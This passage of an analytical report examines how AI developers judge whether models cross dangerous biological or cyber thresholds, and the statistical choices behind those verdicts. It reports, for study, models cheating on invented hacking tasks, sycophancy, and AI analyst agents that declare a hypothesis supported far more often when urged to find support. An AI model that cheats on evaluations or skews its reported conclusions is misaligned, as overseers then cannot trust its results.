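Real tests overlap, so the rules for combining them differ less in practice, but requiring every test to agree that a model has crossed the threshold always favours the reassuring conclusion. Experts can instead weigh the evidence as a whole, considering how reliable each test is and how the results fit together, but nobody can calculate how often this method will miss a dangerous model.

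Anthropic relies on expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, but it gives heavy weight to weaknesses it calls "disqualifying". If a single weakness is enough to keep a model below the threshold, this has the same effect as requiring a high score on every test.

Such a rule makes sense because, if developing a weapon requires several abilities, a model that lacks one of them cannot do the whole job. But this reasoning holds only if the ability is necessary, the attacker's team cannot supply it, and the weakness persists with better prompts and tools. Even human specialists have weaknesses, so a developer that looks long enough will always find something a model does badly.

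The developer therefore needs to fix the list of disqualifying weaknesses in advance. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of passing each independent check for weaknesses, and failing any check disqualifies it from crossing the threshold. With two checks, evaluators will miss the model 36% of the time. If they add two more after seeing how it performs, they will miss it 59% of the time. Anthropic named two disqualifying limitations in its June system card for Mythos 5 and four in its September card for Mythos 5.1. The company had good reasons to report what its testers found, but neither card limits what could count as disqualifying in the next model.

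### Anthropic's verdicts from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the higher threshold was the generalists' success in the crop disease exercise, which came close to directly testing whether the model can replace specialists. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, whereas the two-person teams had taken 16 hours. In separate tests, several experts said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

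Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. When the model went beyond published work, participants needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. This limits how much the model could help a novice, but the threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which would probably include people with some of that expertise.

Anthropic also gave the results less weight because AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests, and because getting the best out of a model takes skill. The Hong trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory, fits this view. But these reasons would apply to any test result, however high, so their weight needs a limit. The company does not say how strong a result would have to be to outweigh them.

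Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and called the catastrophic risk from new weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

In the same kind of crop exercise with Mythos 5.1, specialists did slightly better than generalists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The best generalist team beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. With only five teams, the exercise cannot show whether Mythos 5.1 was better or worse than Mythos 5 at helping generalists match specialists.

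Experts also rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The median among biologists was 2. Two of the three chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. If the first two ratings were both 3, the chemists' median was 3, but the third rating pulled their average down to 2, a full level lower.

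Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not overcome the weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5. It also reported that the new model sometimes misrepresented published findings and produced laboratory plans that ignored practical limits or relied on overconfident estimates. But the experts had tested an earlier version without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but said that the difference between the versions modestly reduced its confidence. The difference matters because Anthropic based its verdict on these weaknesses.

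An independent review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but the reviewers thought the verdict depended too much on subjective ratings from a small group, possibly fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that Anthropic had not gotten the model's best performance on the RNA task. The people who set the human baseline had two to three hours, while the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that this gave the people 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Anthropic's own results give this concern some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it received a larger budget and reports from earlier attempts, though the reports may account for much of the gain.

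The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities, although it had used outside evaluators for other risks. They expected this level of testing to be too shallow for more powerful models.

Three weeks later, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold partly because it did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" of Mythos 5.1. It may have improved on the others. But if one weakness were enough to keep a model below the threshold, such progress would not change the verdict until no weaknesses remained.

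In November, Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.2 using scenarios involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

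The low feasibility scores are the best reason to accept this verdict, because they concern whether a plan might work and don't depend on a list of weaknesses. The working-day estimates are harder to use. The 15-day estimate is far below the 40 to 95 days estimated for Mythos 5, but the tasks were different, so the two exercises don't show a trend.

Mowshowitz accepted the verdict but doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. All four verdicts are plausible as best guesses. They would be much stronger if Anthropic had said beforehand what result would lead to the opposite conclusion, such as generalists matching specialists in most scenarios and experts rating their plans at least 7 out of 10 for feasibility.

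### Explaining why a strong result is safe

In 2025, Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for seldom explaining why strong results indicated safety. OpenAI, for example, said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported for its o3 model, o3 approached the maximum score on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its threshold. DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thought this should be easy.

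Anthropic has since done much of what Stein-Perlman asked. Its 2026 system cards define the thresholds, give benchmarks for the automated tests, present the evidence on both sides, and name the weaknesses that decided the verdict. They include much more of the reasoning than the 2025 reports did, but they still don't specify which results would have reversed the verdict.

Outsiders can also check published reasons. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Biology has had less outside scrutiny. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so.

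### Safeguards without a verdict

A developer can add safeguards without deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold at the time, so it released the model with stronger protections. In June 2026, the company placed Mythos 5 below its higher threshold but still added filters to the public version, Fable 5, to restrict its advanced biological research abilities. It planned to give only vetted users access to those abilities. It later applied the same safeguards to Opus 5.5.

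Expert judgement can also be more cautious than a score. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold despite its low score on one of the virology tasks. The model had also fallen far short of "low concern" on the DNA test, so a rule that required every score to be high would have placed it below the threshold. OpenAI likewise rated Astra "Critical" without a numerical cut-off.

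Such precautions reduce the harm from a mistaken verdict. Even if Mythos 5 was above the higher threshold, ordinary users of Fable 5 still faced filters that would block much of the dangerous help. These safeguards may matter more than the verdict for limiting misuse through the public product.

Filters offer no protection, however, against someone who steals the model. Anthropic kept its existing security for Mythos 5, although it thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the model without safeguards. It said it did not believe such states were currently prioritizing this.

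A developer can also relax a voluntary safeguard without revisiting the verdict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless work, and it continued to restrict fields such as virology and toxicology. Overly broad filters can block useful research that looks much like dangerous research. Anthropic gives the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. The 85% cut may therefore have added little risk, but readers could not tell from the original system card how long the stricter filters would last.

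Outsiders can monitor some of these changes. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to potentially catastrophic, that SecureBio now regularly runs on models from ten developers. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Answering more benign prompts is probably an improvement, but the jump shows how much a model's behaviour can change after release.

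Precaution does not correct the verdict itself, so a mistake about Mythos 5.1 would still have carried over to Opus 5.5. Safeguards can also reduce the attention a verdict gets. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place. That is reasonable as long as the protections work and stay in place.

A developer could make precaution more dependable by introducing safeguards at a warning level below the threshold. An article on gentic.news recommends this because gaps in measurement tend to favour a verdict of "not crossed". Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "near the border", and that phrase could mark such a level if the company defined it and said in advance which safeguards would apply there and what evidence it would need to remove them. Evaluators would still have to judge whether a model had reached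 the warning level, but a mistake at that point would leave a wider margin before the model became dangerous.

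## Multiple comparisons across large evaluation suites

Evaluators often use many tests to decide whether a model has crossed a single threshold. Suppose a suite has 40 independent tests, each comparing a new model with its predecessor, and the new model is no better on any of them. If evaluators treat a p-value below 0.05 as an alarm, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms across all 40 tests is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. On average there will be two.

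An analyst who reports the lowest of four readings makes a dangerous model more likely to look safe. Running more tests has the opposite effect, because a harmless model has more chances to look dangerous on at least one of them. Standard statistical corrections for multiple tests guard against these false alarms, but false alarms are usually the less harmful error in safety work.

### Three corrections

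*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes two error rates that a correction can control. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family of tests that researchers consider together. For m independent tests at level α with no real effects, it is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant results that are false positives. Controlling this rate is less strict, because a researcher with 20 significant results can accept that one of them is probably wrong.

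The table shows invented p-values from six tests of cyberattack skills, with the limit that each p-value must meet under three corrections.

| Skill | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | 0.003 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Finding flaws | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Moving through a network | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
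| Extracting data | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Avoiding detection | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Stealing passwords | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 here. Only exploit writing meets that limit.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate, and it never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. The FDA, the US drug regulator, sets out the steps in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). The method first compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/6. If it passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/5, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. The p-value for finding flaws is below its limit of 0.010, but the one for moving through a network is above its limit of 0.0125, so the method stops with two significant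 results.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. The limit for the i-th smallest p-value is i × 0.05/6. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, then counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant. Here that p-value is 0.021, so three skills are significant.

With no correction, there would be four alarms. The evaluator can report one to four from the same data, so the choice of correction is a researcher degree of freedom.

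### What correction costs

A stricter p-value threshold makes real effects harder to detect. A test at the two-sided 5% level has 80% power when the real effect is 2.80 standard errors, because the estimate then exceeds the required 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0025, so the estimate must exceed 3.02 standard errors. This is larger than the real effect, and power falls to about 41%.

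| Number of tests | Bonferroni limit | Power of each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 41% |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 25% |

A developer running 20 tests could therefore miss a real increase in a dangerous ability more often than it detected one, and could truthfully report that "no result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons". This is weaker evidence of safety than a null result from an uncorrected analysis, even though it sounds more rigorous. To restore 80% power, each test would need about 1.9 times as many tasks.

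Many safety tests have low statistical power even before any correction for multiple comparisons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulated how well eight test suites would detect a halving of a model's rate of harmful responses, from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. If evaluators ran all eight suites and applied a Bonferroni correction, even SafetyBench's power would fall to about 27%. According to the study, a suite too small to compare two models can still be large enough to put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate.

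Drug regulators faced this problem long ago. The European medicines regulator's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002) asks companies to correct for multiple tests when they want to claim that a drug works. But it calls correction "counterproductive" when many tests serve to flag possible harms, and adds that a substantial difference in side effects is a concern whatever its p-value. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017) reports that a revision of the guideline kept this view of safety flags. The FDA's guidance covers safety outcomes that a trial formally tests, but not other safety analyses.

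The comparison with AI is good because drug companies, like AI developers, benefit when a test finds no harm. Evaluators who follow the European approach will get false alarms and need a way to investigate them.

### "Below the threshold on every test"

A developer may instead want to claim that a model is below the danger threshold on all 20 tests. The error to control is then a false claim of safety, and each test can keep its 5% level without correction. If the model is actually above the threshold on even one test, the developer can make the false claim only if that test wrongly shows it to be below, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the same result on the other 19 tests cannot raise that rate. EMEA and the FDA apply the same rule to drugs that must succeed on several measures.

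Safe models can also fail when they must pass every test. If each of 20 independent tests has an 80% chance of showing that a safe model is below the threshold, the model will pass all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. On average, four tests will be inconclusive. The FDA gives the corresponding probability for two measures as 64% and advises companies to think carefully before requiring more than two. It also rejects relaxing the significance level of each test to 6% or 7% to make up for the lost power. The same objection applies to AI, since a model that is dangerous in only one area would then have a 6% or 7% chance of passing.

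A developer whose safe model has four inconclusive results can run larger tests, admit that it has not ruled out the danger, or explain why the four results don't matter. The last option takes the least effort, and it replaces the rule with an overall judgement. In May 2026, Anthropic's "overall conclusion" from its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 was that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. A month later, Anthropic said it had tested Claude Sonnet 5's "overall level of risk" in several areas. Statistics may not be the main reason for this approach. *Section 2* links the judgement calls on Mythos Preview to the model's saturation of many of the tests.

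Larger tests are often affordable. For an 80% chance that a safe model passes all 20 tests, each test needs about 98.9% power, which takes roughly two and a half times as many tasks as 80% power. The added expense is modest for automated tests but serious for laboratory trials with human participants.

### Which tests form a family

The strictness of a correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests the evaluator groups into a family. Suppose a suite has 40 tests, ten of them on cyberattacks, and four of those ten concern an attack on a power grid. One of the four has a p-value of 0.008. At a significance level of 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125 if the family is the four power grid tests, 0.005 if it is the ten cyberattack tests, and 0.00125 if it is the whole suite, so the result is significant only with the smallest family.

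Adding unrelated tests to a wide family can also cancel an alarm. If the developer added six easy tests to the power-grid scenario, the limit would fall to 0.005 and the alarm would disappear, even though the model had not changed. This can happen without bad intent, because suites tend to grow. Narrow families, however, produce more false alarms across the suite. If the 40 tests form ten scenarios, each with its own 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

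Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that the family of tests to correct for should depend on the claim being made. A claim about one hypothesis, such as "this model is better than its predecessor at writing exploits", depends on one test and needs no correction, however many other tests the researchers ran. A claim that the model is better at something, based on at least one significant result out of 20, does need correction because any of the 20 tests could produce a false positive. A claim that requires all 20 results to be significant needs no correction.

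Other philosophers of statistics, notably Deborah Mayo, disagree about the first kind of claim. They hold that if a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the significant one, the relevant error rate is the 64% chance of getting at least one significant result, not 5%. Rubin replies that the 64% applies to a claim the researcher never made, but accepts that hiding the other 19 results can mislead readers in other ways.

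Rubin's approach seems better for alarms. Someone deciding whether to add cyber safeguards needs to know about the model's cyber ability, and the number of biology tests in the same suite is irrelevant to that decision. The disagreement matters less if the developer publishes every result, because readers can then choose their own family of tests.

Researchers can also avoid most of the problem by relying on one main test. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in six models. It had a sound reason not to correct for multiple comparisons, because it tested its main hypothesis once, on all six models together. That test found a difference of 12.8 percentage points (p < 0.001). The study also reports that five of the six models changed in the predicted direction, but this is weaker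 support than it seems. If each model were equally likely to change in either direction, at least five of six would match the prediction 11% of the time.

### Correlated tests

The figures of 87% and 1% assume independent tests, but a model that does unexpectedly well on one hacking test will probably do well on others. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 tests falls from 87% to about 44%, if only high scores count as alarms. The chance that a safe model passes all 20 tests rises from 1% to about 28%.

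Bonferroni and Holm are valid no matter how the tests are correlated, though they become stricter than necessary. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg method works if the tests are independent or positively related, and a stricter version works in other cases.

Correlated tests also distort averages. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected developers' scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. When they listed some benchmarks more than once, models moved an average of 1.95 places in a ranking that weighted every listing equally, and 0.63 places in one that gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions.

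### Comparing many language models

Several 2026 papers apply these corrections to AI benchmarks. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of models, since K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally able models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction, at least one of the six pairs showed a false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. The formula for independent tests gives a higher rate, 26.5%, because it ignores that comparisons sharing a model tend to produce false differences together. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%. A single overall test of whether any of the models differ had a false-positive rate of 5.2%.

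Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open-weight models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five models on four benchmarks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) used published scores for nine models on the original MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. It corrected for multiple comparisons across all 36 pairs of models but focused on the eight pairs with adjacent ranks.

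| Study | Comparisons | Clear differences before correction | After Bonferroni or Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandujano Reyes | 15 pairs | 5 | 3 |
| Kotawala | 40 pairs | 29 | 26 |
| Chandrahas | 8 neighbouring pairs | 8 | 5 |

Kotawala's standard is stricter than ordinary significance because it counts a pair of models as clearly different only if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. The uncorrected figure for Chandrahas comes from applying the simple standard error formula to the published scores. Chandrahas did not have the models' answers to individual questions, so the analysis could not account for all nine models answering the same questions. With those answers, more of the differences might have remained significant.

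Correction removed a minority of the differences in each study, mostly small ones. In Kotawala's data, every gap of more than 15 points survived Bonferroni, and Benjamini–Hochberg removed no gap above 5 points. But borderline results depended on the method. One of the three differences that survived in Mandujano Reyes's main analysis had a p-value of 0.0034 in another defensible analysis, just over the limit of 0.0033.

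Other assumptions can matter more than the number of comparisons. Kotawala also examined the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro. Four were unclear both before and after a Bonferroni correction. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the fact that a model's advantage can be concentrated in a few subjects. Arawjo has compared eleven correction strategies for groups of 3 to 20 models.

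### Dismissing an alarm, or repeating the test

An evaluator who knows that 40 tests produce two false alarms on average may dismiss a single alarm as chance without any formal correction. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, describe a harmless version of this habit, in which researchers who check 20 background variables before an experiment and find one significant difference often just note that they would expect about one by chance.

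In safety work this reasoning can be badly wrong. Suppose that one of the 40 abilities has become dangerous, and that each test has 80% power. On average there will be 0.8 true alarms and 1.95 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance that a given ability is dangerous from 2.5% to about 29%. Most alarms are still false, but few people would ignore a 29% chance that a model can help someone make a weapon.

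The evaluator can check an alarming result by repeating the test with new tasks. The table compares this approach with correcting for multiple comparisons in a suite of 20 independent tests, each with 80% power.

| Procedure | At least one false alarm, if there are no real effects | Chance of detecting a given real effect |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64% | 80% |
| Bonferroni | 5% | 41% |
| Repeat each alarming test with as many new tasks | 5% | 64% |
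| Repeat each alarming test with four times as many new tasks | 5% | 80% |

With 20 tests, repeating each significant result controls false alarms as well as Bonferroni does, because a false alarm must occur twice, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. It also detects far more real effects. If nothing is wrong, an average of only one test in 20 will need repeating, so even the larger repeat adds only about 20% to the total number of tasks.

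Additional runs should be on new tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times, and an average score of 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 because there are still only 20 tasks. More runs of the same tasks would mostly confirm whatever was unusual about them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which models results from nine benchmarks together, shows that more tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks, but only more scaffolds reduce the error from the choice of scaffold.

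Evaluators should also expect the second score to be less alarming even when the danger is real, so a lower score is not reassuring in itself. A result that passes a significance threshold was probably helped by chance, so it tends to overstate the effect. With 80% power, the average exaggeration is about 12%. With 20% power, the first result will typically be more than double the true effect.

Repeating only the tests with alarming results biases the results towards reassurance. An evaluator can reduce this bias by also repeating tests that fell just short of an alarm. If a repeat doesn't reproduce an alarming result, the evaluator can pool both sets of results instead of dismissing the alarm. If there is no time to repeat a test before release, the developer can keep extra safeguards in place until the test has been repeated.

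### Hierarchical models

Gelman and colleagues prefer to estimate all the effects together rather than correct them one by one. They question the usual starting assumption that an effect might be exactly zero. This objection applies well to AI evaluations, because a new model is almost never exactly as capable as the last one, and evaluators need to know how large the difference is.

A hierarchical model treats the results of several tests as related and moves each one towards their average, a step that statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple version, the new estimate for a test is

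wy + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here y is the test's own score, μ is the average across tests, σ is the standard error of the score, and τ is the spread of true ability between tests. The noisier a score is, the further it moves towards the average. This shrinks extreme results that are due to chance, which reduces false alarms without widening every interval.

Gelman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Seven sites showed a significant benefit without correction, five with Bonferroni and six with control of the false discovery rate. Their hierarchical model used information from all the sites to improve each site's estimate. Researchers have since applied hierarchical models to AI. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which a bootstrap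 interval of −5.9 to 1.0 points wrongly suggested that two models were equally good, partly because one of the three tasks had few questions. A hierarchical model reduced the noise from that task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes HiBayES, a hierarchical method designed for AI evaluations.

Partial pooling can also hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model scores 60% on exploit writing, with a standard error of 5 points, and averages 40% across the suite. The danger threshold is 55%. If the analyst estimates that true ability varies between tests with a standard deviation of 5 points, the weight w on the observed score is 0.5 and the estimate for exploit writing falls to 50%, below the threshold. If the standard deviation is 15 points, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 58%, above the threshold.

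The analyst must also decide which tests to pool, much as a correction for multiple comparisons requires choosing a family of tests. Eight sites running one programme plausibly have similar effects, but we have less reason to think that a model's skill at writing exploits resembles its skill at growing viruses. Pooling is easier to justify within one threat scenario, and adding tasks to the alarming test makes its estimate depend less on the other tests. An evaluator who pools can publish the original score next to the adjusted one, so readers can see whether pooling moved a result across the threshold.

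## Measuring how far the choices change the answer

An evaluator who publishes a score both with and without pooling shows readers the effect of one choice. Most evaluations involve many choices, and the effect of one can depend on the others. Researchers can measure the combined effect by giving the same data to many independent teams and comparing their answers, or by having one team run every reasonable combination of choices.

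### Many teams, one dataset

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether a soccer player's skin colour affects the chance of getting a red card, with darker-skinned players sent off more often. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (nearly triple the odds), with a median of 1.31. Peer ratings of the analyses' quality did not explain the differences, so excluding the lower-rated analyses would not have resolved the disagreement.

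Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a larger study in brain imaging. They gave 70 teams scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles, and asked nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on such research, the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the questions. For five of the nine, it was between 22% and 37%. If 33% of teams say yes, two teams picked at random will disagree about 44% of the time.

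These studies may exaggerate how much depends on judgement. In *One data set, many analysts*, Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) trace part of the variation to three pitfalls they consider avoidable. Teams can also reach different conclusions because they are answering slightly different questions. If one team measures how often a model's attacks succeed and another measures whether any attack succeeds, they may reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing about the model. A more precise question would remove this source of variation, but capability thresholds are often imprecise, so in safety evaluation the variation caused by vague questions is part of what needs measuring.

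### Running every combination

In a multiverse analysis, a team lists the choices it faces and the defensible options for each, runs every combination, and reports all the results. Ten choices with two options each already give 1,024 analyses.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson described the specification curve in 2020. It plots the results in order from lowest to highest, above a grid that marks the options behind each one. Readers can see whether the conclusion holds across all the results and, if it doesn't, which options go with which results.

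Teams in a many-analyst study make whatever choices they think best, including some the organisers never thought of. A multiverse analysis covers only the choices on its list, but covers them systematically, so it can separate their effects.

### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies are rare because they require dozens of teams and take months or years. AI agents can now do a similar job in minutes. Miao and colleagues had agents analyze four datasets: an international survey of social attitudes, a US health survey (for the effects of coffee), a survey of US adolescents (for social media and mental health), and a collection of gut bacteria samples (for body weight). For each question, they assigned one view to 20 agents and the opposing view to another 20. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs.

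Only the immigration question allowed a direct comparison with people. Human researchers with opposing views on immigration had reported effects that differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points of support for welfare per percentage point of immigration. The effects reported by the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, about 72% as much, but their gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times the human one. The agents therefore give a rough idea of how far human estimates might vary, but they are a poor guide to the statistical significance that humans would report.

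The agents logged every analysis they tried, including those they did not report. Miao and colleagues added agents with no assigned view, removed analyses that failed an AI review, and built a specification curve from the remaining 4,392. Of these, 71% gave a negative effect of immigration on support for welfare and 29% a positive one. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. A positive result was much less likely when the analysis used the share of residents born abroad, and much more likely when it used the rate of migration. Given only descriptions of the choices behind two randomly drawn analyses, one with a positive result and one with a negative result, a statistical model could identify the positive one 92% of the time. An analyst who knows the field may be able to make similar predictions, and so choose an analysis that favours a particular result before running anything.

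To judge whether a published result is unusual among the possible analyses, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

The m-value, unlike a p-value, compares a result with other analyses of the same data. On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than sampling did.

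If human researchers had picked their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% of the analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, and among statistically significant results, 40% did. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods the agents seldom try, since about 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never produced. A small m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method, but the method may still be the best one.

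### Beliefs, instructions and verdicts

Other 2026 studies differ on how easily a belief sways an AI analyst. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the soccer data and a METR trial of AI help with coding. An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the runs, and even these often reached opposite conclusions. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but encouraging them to search for support made a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most encouraging instructions, depending on the dataset.

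In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. Assigning the agents a belief against immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Miao and colleagues may have reached a conflicting result because their agents had to recall their perspective before every round and then pick a single result from 100, which gave a belief more opportunities to have an effect. The studies also used different models.

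Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mainly because it left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. This may be the most important result of the three studies for safety evaluation, because a developer with no rule for what counts as crossing the threshold could publish every score from a multiverse analysis and still choose its verdict freely.

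### An invented evaluation with 24 readings

Suppose a developer has said it will add safeguards once a model completes hacking tasks at least as often as human specialists. The model attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once with a small token budget and once with a large one. All the numbers here are invented.

With the small budget, the model cheats in 20 runs. Without cheating, it completes every step in 32 runs and misses only one minor step in another 4. With the large budget, it cheats in 25 runs, completes every step without cheating in 39, and misses only one minor step in another 12. The evaluators could require every step or allow one missed minor step. They could also count cheating as failure, exclude it or count it as success, the same three treatments METR tried on GPT-5.6 Sol. Combined with the two budgets, these choices give 12 possible scores.

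| Token budget | Scoring rule | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating excluded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Every step | 32% | 40% | 52% |
| Small | One minor miss allowed | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Large | Every step | 39% | 52% | 64% |
| Large | One minor miss allowed | 51% | 68% | 76% |

The specialists complete 48% of the tasks with two hours for each and 60% with a day for each. For simplicity, these baselines are the same under either scoring rule. Comparing each of the 12 scores with both baselines gives 24 readings. Seven of the scores reach 48%, and three of those also reach 60%, so the model crosses the threshold in 10 of the 24 readings.

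| Choice | Readings that cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Treatment of cheating | Failure 1 of 8, excluded 3 of 8, success 6 of 8 |
| Token budget | Small 2 of 12, large 8 of 12 |
| Baseline | Two hours 7 of 12, one day 3 of 12 |
| Scoring rule | Every step 4 of 12, one miss allowed 6 of 12 |

The treatment of cheating matters most. Counting cheating as a success rather than a failure changes the verdict in five of eight cases. Switching the token budget changes it in six of 12, the baseline in four of 12 and the scoring rule in two of 12.

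A developer that published only the 32% would be reporting the lowest of 12 scores. The m-value of that score is 1/12, or about 0.08, counting only scores of 32% or lower and without the doubling. Readers of the full table would see that the verdict depends mainly on how they regard cheating and how many tokens an attacker can afford.

### Deciding which options are reasonable

Someone has to choose which options to list, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose the developer argues that cheating should never count as success. That removes eight readings, and the model crosses the threshold in four of the remaining 16. All four use the large token budget, so the budget becomes the choice that matters most. The developer's argument would be reasonable for a test of software work but weaker for a test of hacking like this one. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as reasonable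 depends on the standards one chooses. With an AI auditor, whoever writes its instructions still has to choose those standards.

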